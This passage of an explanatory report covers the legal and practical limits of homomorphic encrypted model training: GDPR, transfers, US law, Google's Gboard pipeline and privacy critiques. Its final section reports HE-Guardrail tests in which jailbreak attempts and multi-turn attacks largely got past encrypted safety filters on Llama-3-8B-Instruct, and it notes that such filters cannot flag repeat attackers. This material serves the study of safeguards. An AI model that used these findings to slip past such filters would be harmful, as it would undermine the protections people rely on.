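- **Someone else may decrypt.** A person can be identifiable through a method that another party controls, and the EDPB mentions decryption as an example. The question is how likely the holder is to get that party's help.
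- **The data may travel.** If the holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data become personal for the holder as well. Encrypted training normally sends its results back to the client, who has the key. Taken literally, this rule could therefore make the results personal data for any server.
- **Thieves may collect both halves.** In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares scrambled information but keeps the originals on poorly protected servers. Hackers could intercept the one and steal the other, so the information is not anonymous from their perspective. A hospital that keeps its key on an outdated machine has the same problem.
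- **Technology may improve.** The assessment has to include foreseeable developments, and the EDPB recommends repeating it periodically.

The EDPB is also sceptical of two arguments that researchers use in place of a proof. The first is that a provider has no motive to misbehave, which *HE-DAP* argues from the provider's business interests. The EDPB cautions against relying on this because motives are hard to demonstrate and may change, though it does consider the risks an organisation would run by identifying people. The second is that a contract forbids two servers to combine their shares (section 8). The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, since the parties can revise or ignore it.

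An organisation can also be responsible for data it cannot access. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice case in which an organisation that helped determine the purposes and means of processing counted as a joint controller without seeing the data. So a company that decided to train its next model on its customers' encrypted photographs would probably be a controller, even if only the customers could decrypt the result.

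### The change to the definition that stalled

The European Commission proposed writing a more provider-friendly test into the GDPR itself. GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* dates the Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, to 19 November 2025. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person with means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

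This definition would have settled, in the holder's favour, whether sending data to someone who can read them makes them personal data for the holder. An independent company that trained on ciphertexts could have returned the results to the keyholder without those results becoming personal data in the company's own hands. It is less clear how the definition would have affected an ordinary processor.

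According to GRC Report, the EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor supported simplification but opposed the new definition. National governments began editing the text in the Council of the EU, and its presidency circulated a marked-up version in February, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). By 21 May the new test was gone, along with two more of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Truth on the Market, which is critical of the regulators, had earlier predicted that without institutional reform they would read even the new exemptions narrowly.

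The Council of the EU announced its final negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The Council will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, so a provider planning for 2027 should assume that the current definition will still apply.

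### Sending ciphertexts abroad

The law on transfers outside Europe gives more weight to encrypted training. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. The EDPB then published recommendations on extra safeguards, finalised in 2021, that distinguish three situations relevant here.

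| Arrangement | The EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|
| Storage and other uses that need no readable data | Encryption is an effective safeguard if it is strong enough for as long as the data must stay secret, and only the exporter or a trusted party in Europe (or a country with adequate protection) holds the keys |
| Data split between processors in different countries | Effective if no part identifies anyone, the countries' authorities do not cooperate to combine the parts, and any joint computation withstands cheating |
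| A cloud service that needs readable data, in a country whose authorities have excessive powers | The EDPB could not think of an effective technical safeguard |

Ordinary cloud training falls in the last row. Encrypted training turns it into a use that needs no readable data, which is probably its clearest legal advantage in Europe. The EDPB also asks for software without known vulnerabilities, so the hospital would have to consider the key-recovery attacks in section 5, especially if it shares decrypted results.

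The EDPB's conditions for split data support section 8's case for using companies from two different countries. The condition about cheating rules out protocols that protect only against honest-but-curious servers. Sealed hardware fits the recommendations poorly because the machine abroad receives the data key and processes readable records.

Few transfers to the United States currently depend on any of this, because in 2023 the Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send data to certified American firms without extra safeguards. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by the French politician Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and he appealed. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a hospital might reasonably use encryption in case the court strikes down this one too.

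### Orders to the provider

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. The Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt that data, and the data-sharing agreements it allows with other governments cannot require this either.

In response to an order, the French hospital's provider could therefore supply the ciphertexts, the evaluation keys, the program, and its logs and billing records, none of which would reveal a diagnosis. If the provider also held a decrypted copy of the CKKS model, it would have to hand that over too, and the authorities could then use the key-recovery attack from section 5 unless the hospital had added enough noise.

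A government may also try to change the system instead of collecting the data in it. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act, ministers can order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025, after press reports of such an order, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option for iCloud backups from British users. With encrypted training, the hospital applies the encryption, so the provider has none of its own to remove. But if the provider supplies the hospital's encryption software, an order could in principle target the next update, so the hospital would need to inspect each version before installing it.

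Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although other grounds for a transfer may still apply. The EDPB's draft guidelines list Article 48 among the processor's own obligations. A provider that sent unreadable ciphertexts to an American court could therefore be questioned by a European regulator. The hospital's patients would be safe, but the provider would still face a conflict between the two legal systems.

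### American health law

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, uses the term business associate for a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits identifiable health information for a hospital. Under the US health department's 2016 guidance on cloud computing, a provider is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted patient data and has no key to decrypt it.

The department's reasoning also applies to encrypted training. Encryption keeps data confidential, but it doesn't prevent malware from corrupting the data or ensure access to it in an emergency. Homomorphic ciphertexts are also easier to tamper with than ordinary ones, as section 5 showed. The provider and hospital therefore need a business associate agreement, and the provider must report security incidents. Some duties become lighter. For example, if the hospital alone controls who can see the data, its access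 controls may satisfy the rule for both.

A hospital can avoid the agreement by de-identifying the records, which means removing 18 kinds of identifier or having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical. The contrast with encryption supports this, because a provider may have no HIPAA duties when it holds readable diagnoses without names, but has all of them when it holds ciphertexts that nobody there can open.

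If encrypted data leak but the key does not, the hospital normally doesn't have to notify patients. However, the department's list of accepted methods refers to NIST guidance on encrypting data in storage and in transit, and does not mention homomorphic encryption. A careful hospital could encrypt its CKKS ciphertexts again with an ordinary cipher such as AES whenever they are stored or sent over a network. During training, the provider would have to remove that extra layer, and the hospital would have to argue that CKKS alone is good enough.

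### The bulk-data rule

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, is meant to keep Americans' data away from China, Russia and four other countries. It covers health data on more than 10,000 people and genomic data on more than 100. The rule applies even if the data is anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted.

If an American hospital with 50,000 patient records wants to hire a Chinese-owned cloud company, the rule treats the deal as a restricted transaction. The deal may go ahead only if the hospital meets security requirements from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. These include organisational requirements, such as controls on who can access the hospital's systems, and a combination of technical measures that keeps the company from obtaining usable data. CISA's list of technical measures includes privacy-enhancing technologies such as homomorphic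 encryption.

The hospital could therefore use encrypted computation to help make an otherwise unlawful contract lawful. Homomorphic encryption is only one of several options, and the hospital could also mask the data or deny the company access to them. For bulk genomic data, the rule forbids such contracts altogether. Whether the company counts as having access does not depend on the security measures, so encrypting the genomes would not make the contract lawful.

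### Standards and regulators' advice

A formal standard would make it easier to argue that a scheme is state of the art. *Homomorphic Encryption Standard*, by Albrecht and colleagues, is a community document that no government issued. The international bodies ISO and IEC published a standard for homomorphic encryption in 2019, but it covers only two older schemes. Each can add ciphertexts but not multiply them, so a server could not use them for the training in section 3. ISO and IEC have since been drafting a series on fully homomorphic encryption, with a part for CKKS.

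NIST, whose approval matters for both US government contracts and HIPAA, has not approved any homomorphic scheme for general use. It has invited researchers to submit fully homomorphic schemes as part of a wider project on threshold cryptography, in which several parties share a key. This is a step towards recommendations, but an agency that must use approved cryptography would still need to encrypt the homomorphic ciphertexts again with AES.

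The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has been the most encouraging of the regulators. Its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies covers homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation, federated learning and trusted execution environments. The office advised organisations that share large amounts of personal data to consider adopting these technologies within five years, but warned that they do not make an organisation compliant by themselves.

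Data minimisation requires organisations to process only the personal data they need for their purpose. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, note that regulators have imposed large fines for breaking this principle, but that practitioners remain unsure which privacy techniques satisfy it. Their running example is a hospital that sends patient data to a cloud provider to train a disease model. They count any change that leaves an attacker with less information as minimisation, and judge it separately for each point where an attacker might get in.

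By that measure, encrypted training protects data very well from the provider. It does not protect against an intruder at the hospital or reduce the data the hospital collects. If the model does not need patients' religion or postcode, encrypting those columns will not satisfy a regulator who asks why the hospital included them.

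## What does hiding the data leave undecided?

Encrypted training controls who can read the records during training, but it doesn't determine who should own the model, whether the hospital had any right to train on its patients' records, or who would notice if the training job were harmful.

### Who gets the model

The provider can't use a model it has trained under the client's key (section 1). This suits the hospital, and also a provider that rents out GPUs by the hour, since encrypted training takes far longer. But it doesn't work for a company that wants to improve its keyboard or chatbot with what its users type.

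Such a company can change who is able to decrypt, but each change requires the users to trust somebody again.

| Who can decrypt | What the company gets | Whom the users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each user, with their own key | A model it can't read | Nobody else, if their own device is safe |
| The company | The model and all the data | The company, as they do now |
| Several organisations that each hold part of the key | Whatever they agree to decrypt | Enough of them to refuse an improper request |
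| Sealed hardware that releases only noisy results | A model with a limit on what it reveals about each user | The chip makers, the program, and whoever can physically reach the machines |

If the company holds the key, encryption still hides the data from any cloud provider whose machines the company rents, but this protects the company more than its users.

### Google's keyboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses sealed hardware and noisy results. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the process:

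1. The phone prepares training examples and fetches a public key from a key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware.
2. The phone checks a public log for two entries, the key service's software and an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the training program and fingerprints of the software that will run it.
3. The phone encrypts the examples, ties them to that policy and uploads them once.
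4. The key service gives the decryption key only to sealed machines whose software matches the policy.
5. Those machines train the model, add noise, and release the noisy model to Google.

The chips work on readable data, so this is not encrypted training in the sense used in earlier sections. Daly and colleagues call it federated learning. In 2024, some of them redefined that term to depend on who controls the data rather than where the computation runs. Google's previous system kept the examples on the phone and sent only gradients.

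The new system gives Google a usable model sooner. The previous system took 38 days to train a Japanese language model and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The rest never received a task or never finished one. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

Having the uploads ready also reduces the noise needed. One English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, so it used the 11.8 million uploads 32.5 million times in total. Spread evenly, that puts each phone in at most three rounds. The previous system had to take phones as they became available, and one phone could take part in eight rounds. A phone that takes part less often has less influence to hide, so the noise level σ needed for the same guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

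Daly and colleagues state their guarantees in zCDP, a variant of differential privacy whose values add up when someone uses the same data again. A zCDP budget of ρ implies

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The best new English model has a budget of 0.215, against 0.641 for the one Google was using. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these budgets correspond to ε values of about 3.4 and 6.1. By the reasoning in section 6, someone who starts out 1% sure that a particular phone contributed could become at most about 23% sure after studying the new model, and 81% sure after studying the old one. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with either model.

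Outsiders can read the program in the log, check that it adds enough noise, and rebuild the rest of the software from its source code to compare fingerprints. An operator who could rerun a training round would get two noisy versions of the same result and could average away some of the noise, as in section 5. To prevent this, the key service records how far each program has got. If a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206, its replacement can resume only from round 200 or later.

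While the program runs, the operator can load a secret step that transforms each user's data separately. Auditors can check that noise still protects the result, but they can't see what the step extracts from users' typing.

Users also have to trust AMD's and Intel's chips, and the attacks in section 9 affected both. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed hardware has known limitations. A break in this hardware would do more damage than before because the uploads now contain the training examples themselves. The uploads expire after a set period, such as 30 days, but the key service enforces this only on a "best-effort basis". The phone's checks run in software that Google supplies, so they have the same weakness as the provider-written encryption program in section 2.

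So far the system has trained models with up to 10 million weights. Daly and colleagues say much larger models may need GPUs in the sealed machines.

### The right to use the data

Phone owners can opt out of contributing to these models, so people who never find the setting may take part without knowing it. Encryption and noise can't show whether that is an acceptable way to get their data.

Confidentiality is only part of one of the six principles in Article 5(1) of the GDPR. The other five require processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, require data to be accurate, and limit the purposes of processing, the amount of data and how long it is stored. Veale, Binns and Ausloos (2018) observe in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* that research on privacy technology aims almost entirely at preventing disclosure.

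Suppose the hospital trains its readmission model under encryption, and an insurer then uses the model to charge more to people who are likely to return. The provider has learned nothing about any patient, but the patients are still worse off. The server would have done the same arithmetic if the hospital had wanted the model to plan home visits, or if thieves had stolen the records and rented the GPUs.

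The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for the training, such as consent or a task in the public interest, and a further ground because health data has special protection. It has to settle both before it encrypts anything. Google's access policies help limit the purposes the data is used for, since they prevent Google from processing an upload with a program the policy doesn't list. But they don't restrict what Google does with the finished model.

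Patients also have little say over how much data goes into training. Staab and colleagues distinguish techniques that reduce the data before it leaves the person from techniques applied later, which require the person to trust everyone who handled the data before then. By the time a hospital encrypts its files, the patients have handed everything over, and the hospital alone decides which columns to drop.

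### When nobody can find a record

If Anna Keller asks the hospital what it holds about her, the hospital can show her the readable record, correct it or delete it. Changing the provider's encrypted copy takes more work, because one ciphertext holds values from thousands of patients. The hospital can have the server multiply the ciphertext by a mask with zeros in Keller's positions, which erases her values and reveals to the provider only which positions they occupied. The provider then has to delete the old ciphertexts.

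Removing Keller's influence from the model is harder. The server would have to retrain without her record, which would take another 8.7 days for the paraphrase job from section 4. A hospital would probably collect such requests and retrain occasionally. Training with differential privacy would leave less of Keller's influence to remove, but a regulator might not accept that as erasure.

The problem is worse when the organisation holding the data can't tell whose data it is. In late 2016, Transport for London logged more than 500 million connection requests from phones at 54 stations. It scrambled each phone's hardware address, put up posters about the trial and consulted the regulator. It later refused a freedom-of-information request for the data because matching it with other sources might still identify passengers. Four places and times are enough to single out most people in a location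 dataset.

Veale and colleagues use this trial and Apple's Siri to show how a protective measure can leave people identifiable to a capable attacker while making it hard for the organisation to honour their rights. An attacker can act on a good guess, but an organisation that guesses wrong and sends one passenger's journeys to another usually breaks the law it is trying to follow. The organisation ends up with fewer duties, and passengers bear a risk that they can no longer manage.

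Article 11 of the GDPR largely allows this outcome. A controller that can show it is unable to identify someone doesn't have to provide access, correction or erasure, unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. Veale and colleagues suggest that organisations build separate systems to handle such requests, including systems that use information people volunteer. They also want organisations to explain the trade-off in their impact assessments and tell people about it.

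The argument about risk is much weaker for well-encrypted data, because a thief without the key can't identify anyone. The argument about control still applies, because the operator of Google's system can't open an upload to show it to the user or correct it. Uploads are eventually erased when they expire, but this happens for everyone at once and not on request.

### Do these techniques entrench large firms?

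Michael Veale, a legal scholar who co-wrote that study, has since extended the criticism to entire platforms. *Denied by Design*, as summarised in Veale's list of *Publications*, warns that companies are starting to encrypt the workings of the systems that recommend content and allocate services, some for privacy and others to avoid liability for what they would otherwise see. The systems' own developers can then lack the feedback they need to improve them, and outside researchers with a legal right to data have even less to work with.

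*Some commonly held but shaky assumptions about data, privacy and power* (Veale, 2025) also challenges the idea that a firm's power comes mainly from the data it holds. A large firm doesn't need to hold the data if it can organise a computation across other people's devices and make them follow its protocol. Gboard fits this description. A competitor could copy Google's training program from the public log, but it would still lack the 17.8 million phones. If a competition authority ordered Google to share the training data, Google could answer that it has none it can read.

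*You Still See Me* (2024) makes a related point about surveillance, arguing that compliance with privacy law can give cover for combining more data. For example, secure multi-party computation lets organisations join information they used to hold separately, as Google and Mastercard did with data about their users. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *The ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, warn that reducing privacy to confidentiality can entrench existing concentrations of power. They draw on two abandoned projects, Apple's plan to check users' photos for known child-abuse images and Google's Privacy Sandbox for online advertising.

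The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) takes a more favourable view. It calls federated learning promising and says it reduces privacy risks because the raw data stays on people's devices. But that reason doesn't apply to Google's new system, in which the training data leaves the phone.

A better reply is that large firms would otherwise train on readable data, so the technique makes users safer without making the firms more powerful. Whether this is true depends on what would have happened without the technique. Google was already training Gboard's models on people's typing, so the new system mostly replaces an existing practice. The deal with Mastercard looks more like a new use of data that the technique made possible. The criticism also has little force when a hospital trains its own model under its own key, since the provider earns only its fee.

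Transparency about a system may not give users an informed choice. In a user study, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that people felt more comfortable sharing data when sealed hardware came with greater transparency, but had misconceptions about what that transparency meant.

### Jobs that nobody can check

Cloud companies forbid some uses of their machines and can enforce those rules partly by looking at what customers do. A provider that handles only ciphertexts can't tell whether a client is training on stolen records or fine-tuning a language model to write scam messages. It can still refuse customers it knows nothing about and act on complaints.

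This conflict affects which services companies encrypt. Meta recently removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's messages. *Instagram’s Encryption U-Turn and the Unfulfilled Promises of Data Protection by Design* explains that encryption by default would have prevented the platform's own systems from reading messages, which conflicted with its business model and with growing pressure from child-safety rules. Hardly anyone had switched the option on, and Meta kept encryption on WhatsApp, where it is a core feature.

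A provider can keep some checking by running a safety filter on the encrypted data itself. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, built this for encrypted prediction, in which the server owns a language model and a client sends encrypted requests. The filter computes an encrypted g, which is close to 1 for a harmless request and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server then returns

g × (answer) + (1 − g) × (refusal) + (1 − g) × (noise)

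This is the encrypted selection from section 3 with noise added. The noise is necessary because g is never exactly 0. Suppose the model chooses among four words, its answer is the first word, and the refusal is the fourth. With g = 0.01 and no noise, the client would decrypt (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99) and could tell from the 0.01 which word the filter had blocked. With noise, the client gets something like (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94), where the refusal still has the largest value but the client can't tell which word was blocked.

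Min and colleagues tested three filters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 2,215 attempts to get harmful answers out of it.

| Filter | Attempts that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused, out of 1,805 | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | Not applicable | None |
| Llama Guard, a separate model that reads the request | 7.1% | 33 | About 140 GiB |
| JBShield, which reads the main model's internal state | 11.0% | 1 | About 5 GiB |
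| GradSafe, which looks at gradients | 10.8% | 3 | About 110 GiB |

Encryption barely changed the filters' decisions, which matched those of the ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases. But the filters themselves are weak, as the best one stopped about a third of the harmful answers and two made practically no difference. None of them delayed the response, because they ran on a second GPU and finished before the main model had written its 200 tokens. Llama Guard can avoid the extra memory by sharing ciphertexts with the main model, but the server then handles eight requests at a time instead of sixteen.

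Llama Guard barely reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several messages, from 16.3% with no filter to 16.2%. Hiding the data also prevents staff from reading suspicious conversations, as they could on an ordinary service. The server doesn't see the filter's result either, so it can't suspend an account that repeatedly attempts attacks.

In encrypted training, the server could run a filter on each training text and multiply that text's gradient by g. Running an encrypted filter on every text would further slow a job that is already extremely slow. If the filter wrongly rejected harmless training texts as often as Llama Guard rejected harmless requests, it would drop about 68 of the paraphrase job's 3,700 examples, and the server couldn't tell which. With sealed hardware, an ordinary filter could process the data inside the chip and output only its verdict. That would be much faster,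 but the secrecy of the client's data would again depend on the chip.

Governments want access to encrypted data, and some cryptographers are designing "lawful-surveillance protocols" that would let authorities open it without weakening everyone else's security. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, argues that people who defend privacy only as a form of security have little basis for opposing such protocols. If they object to government access only because it creates security holes, they have no objection left once the holes are closed.

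A safety filter raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Whoever maintains it decides what counts as abuse. They could add political leaflets to a list of scam messages, and the client would notice no change in the ciphertexts. If the provider had to publish each version of the filter in a log, as Google does with its training programs, outsiders could at least spot the change.
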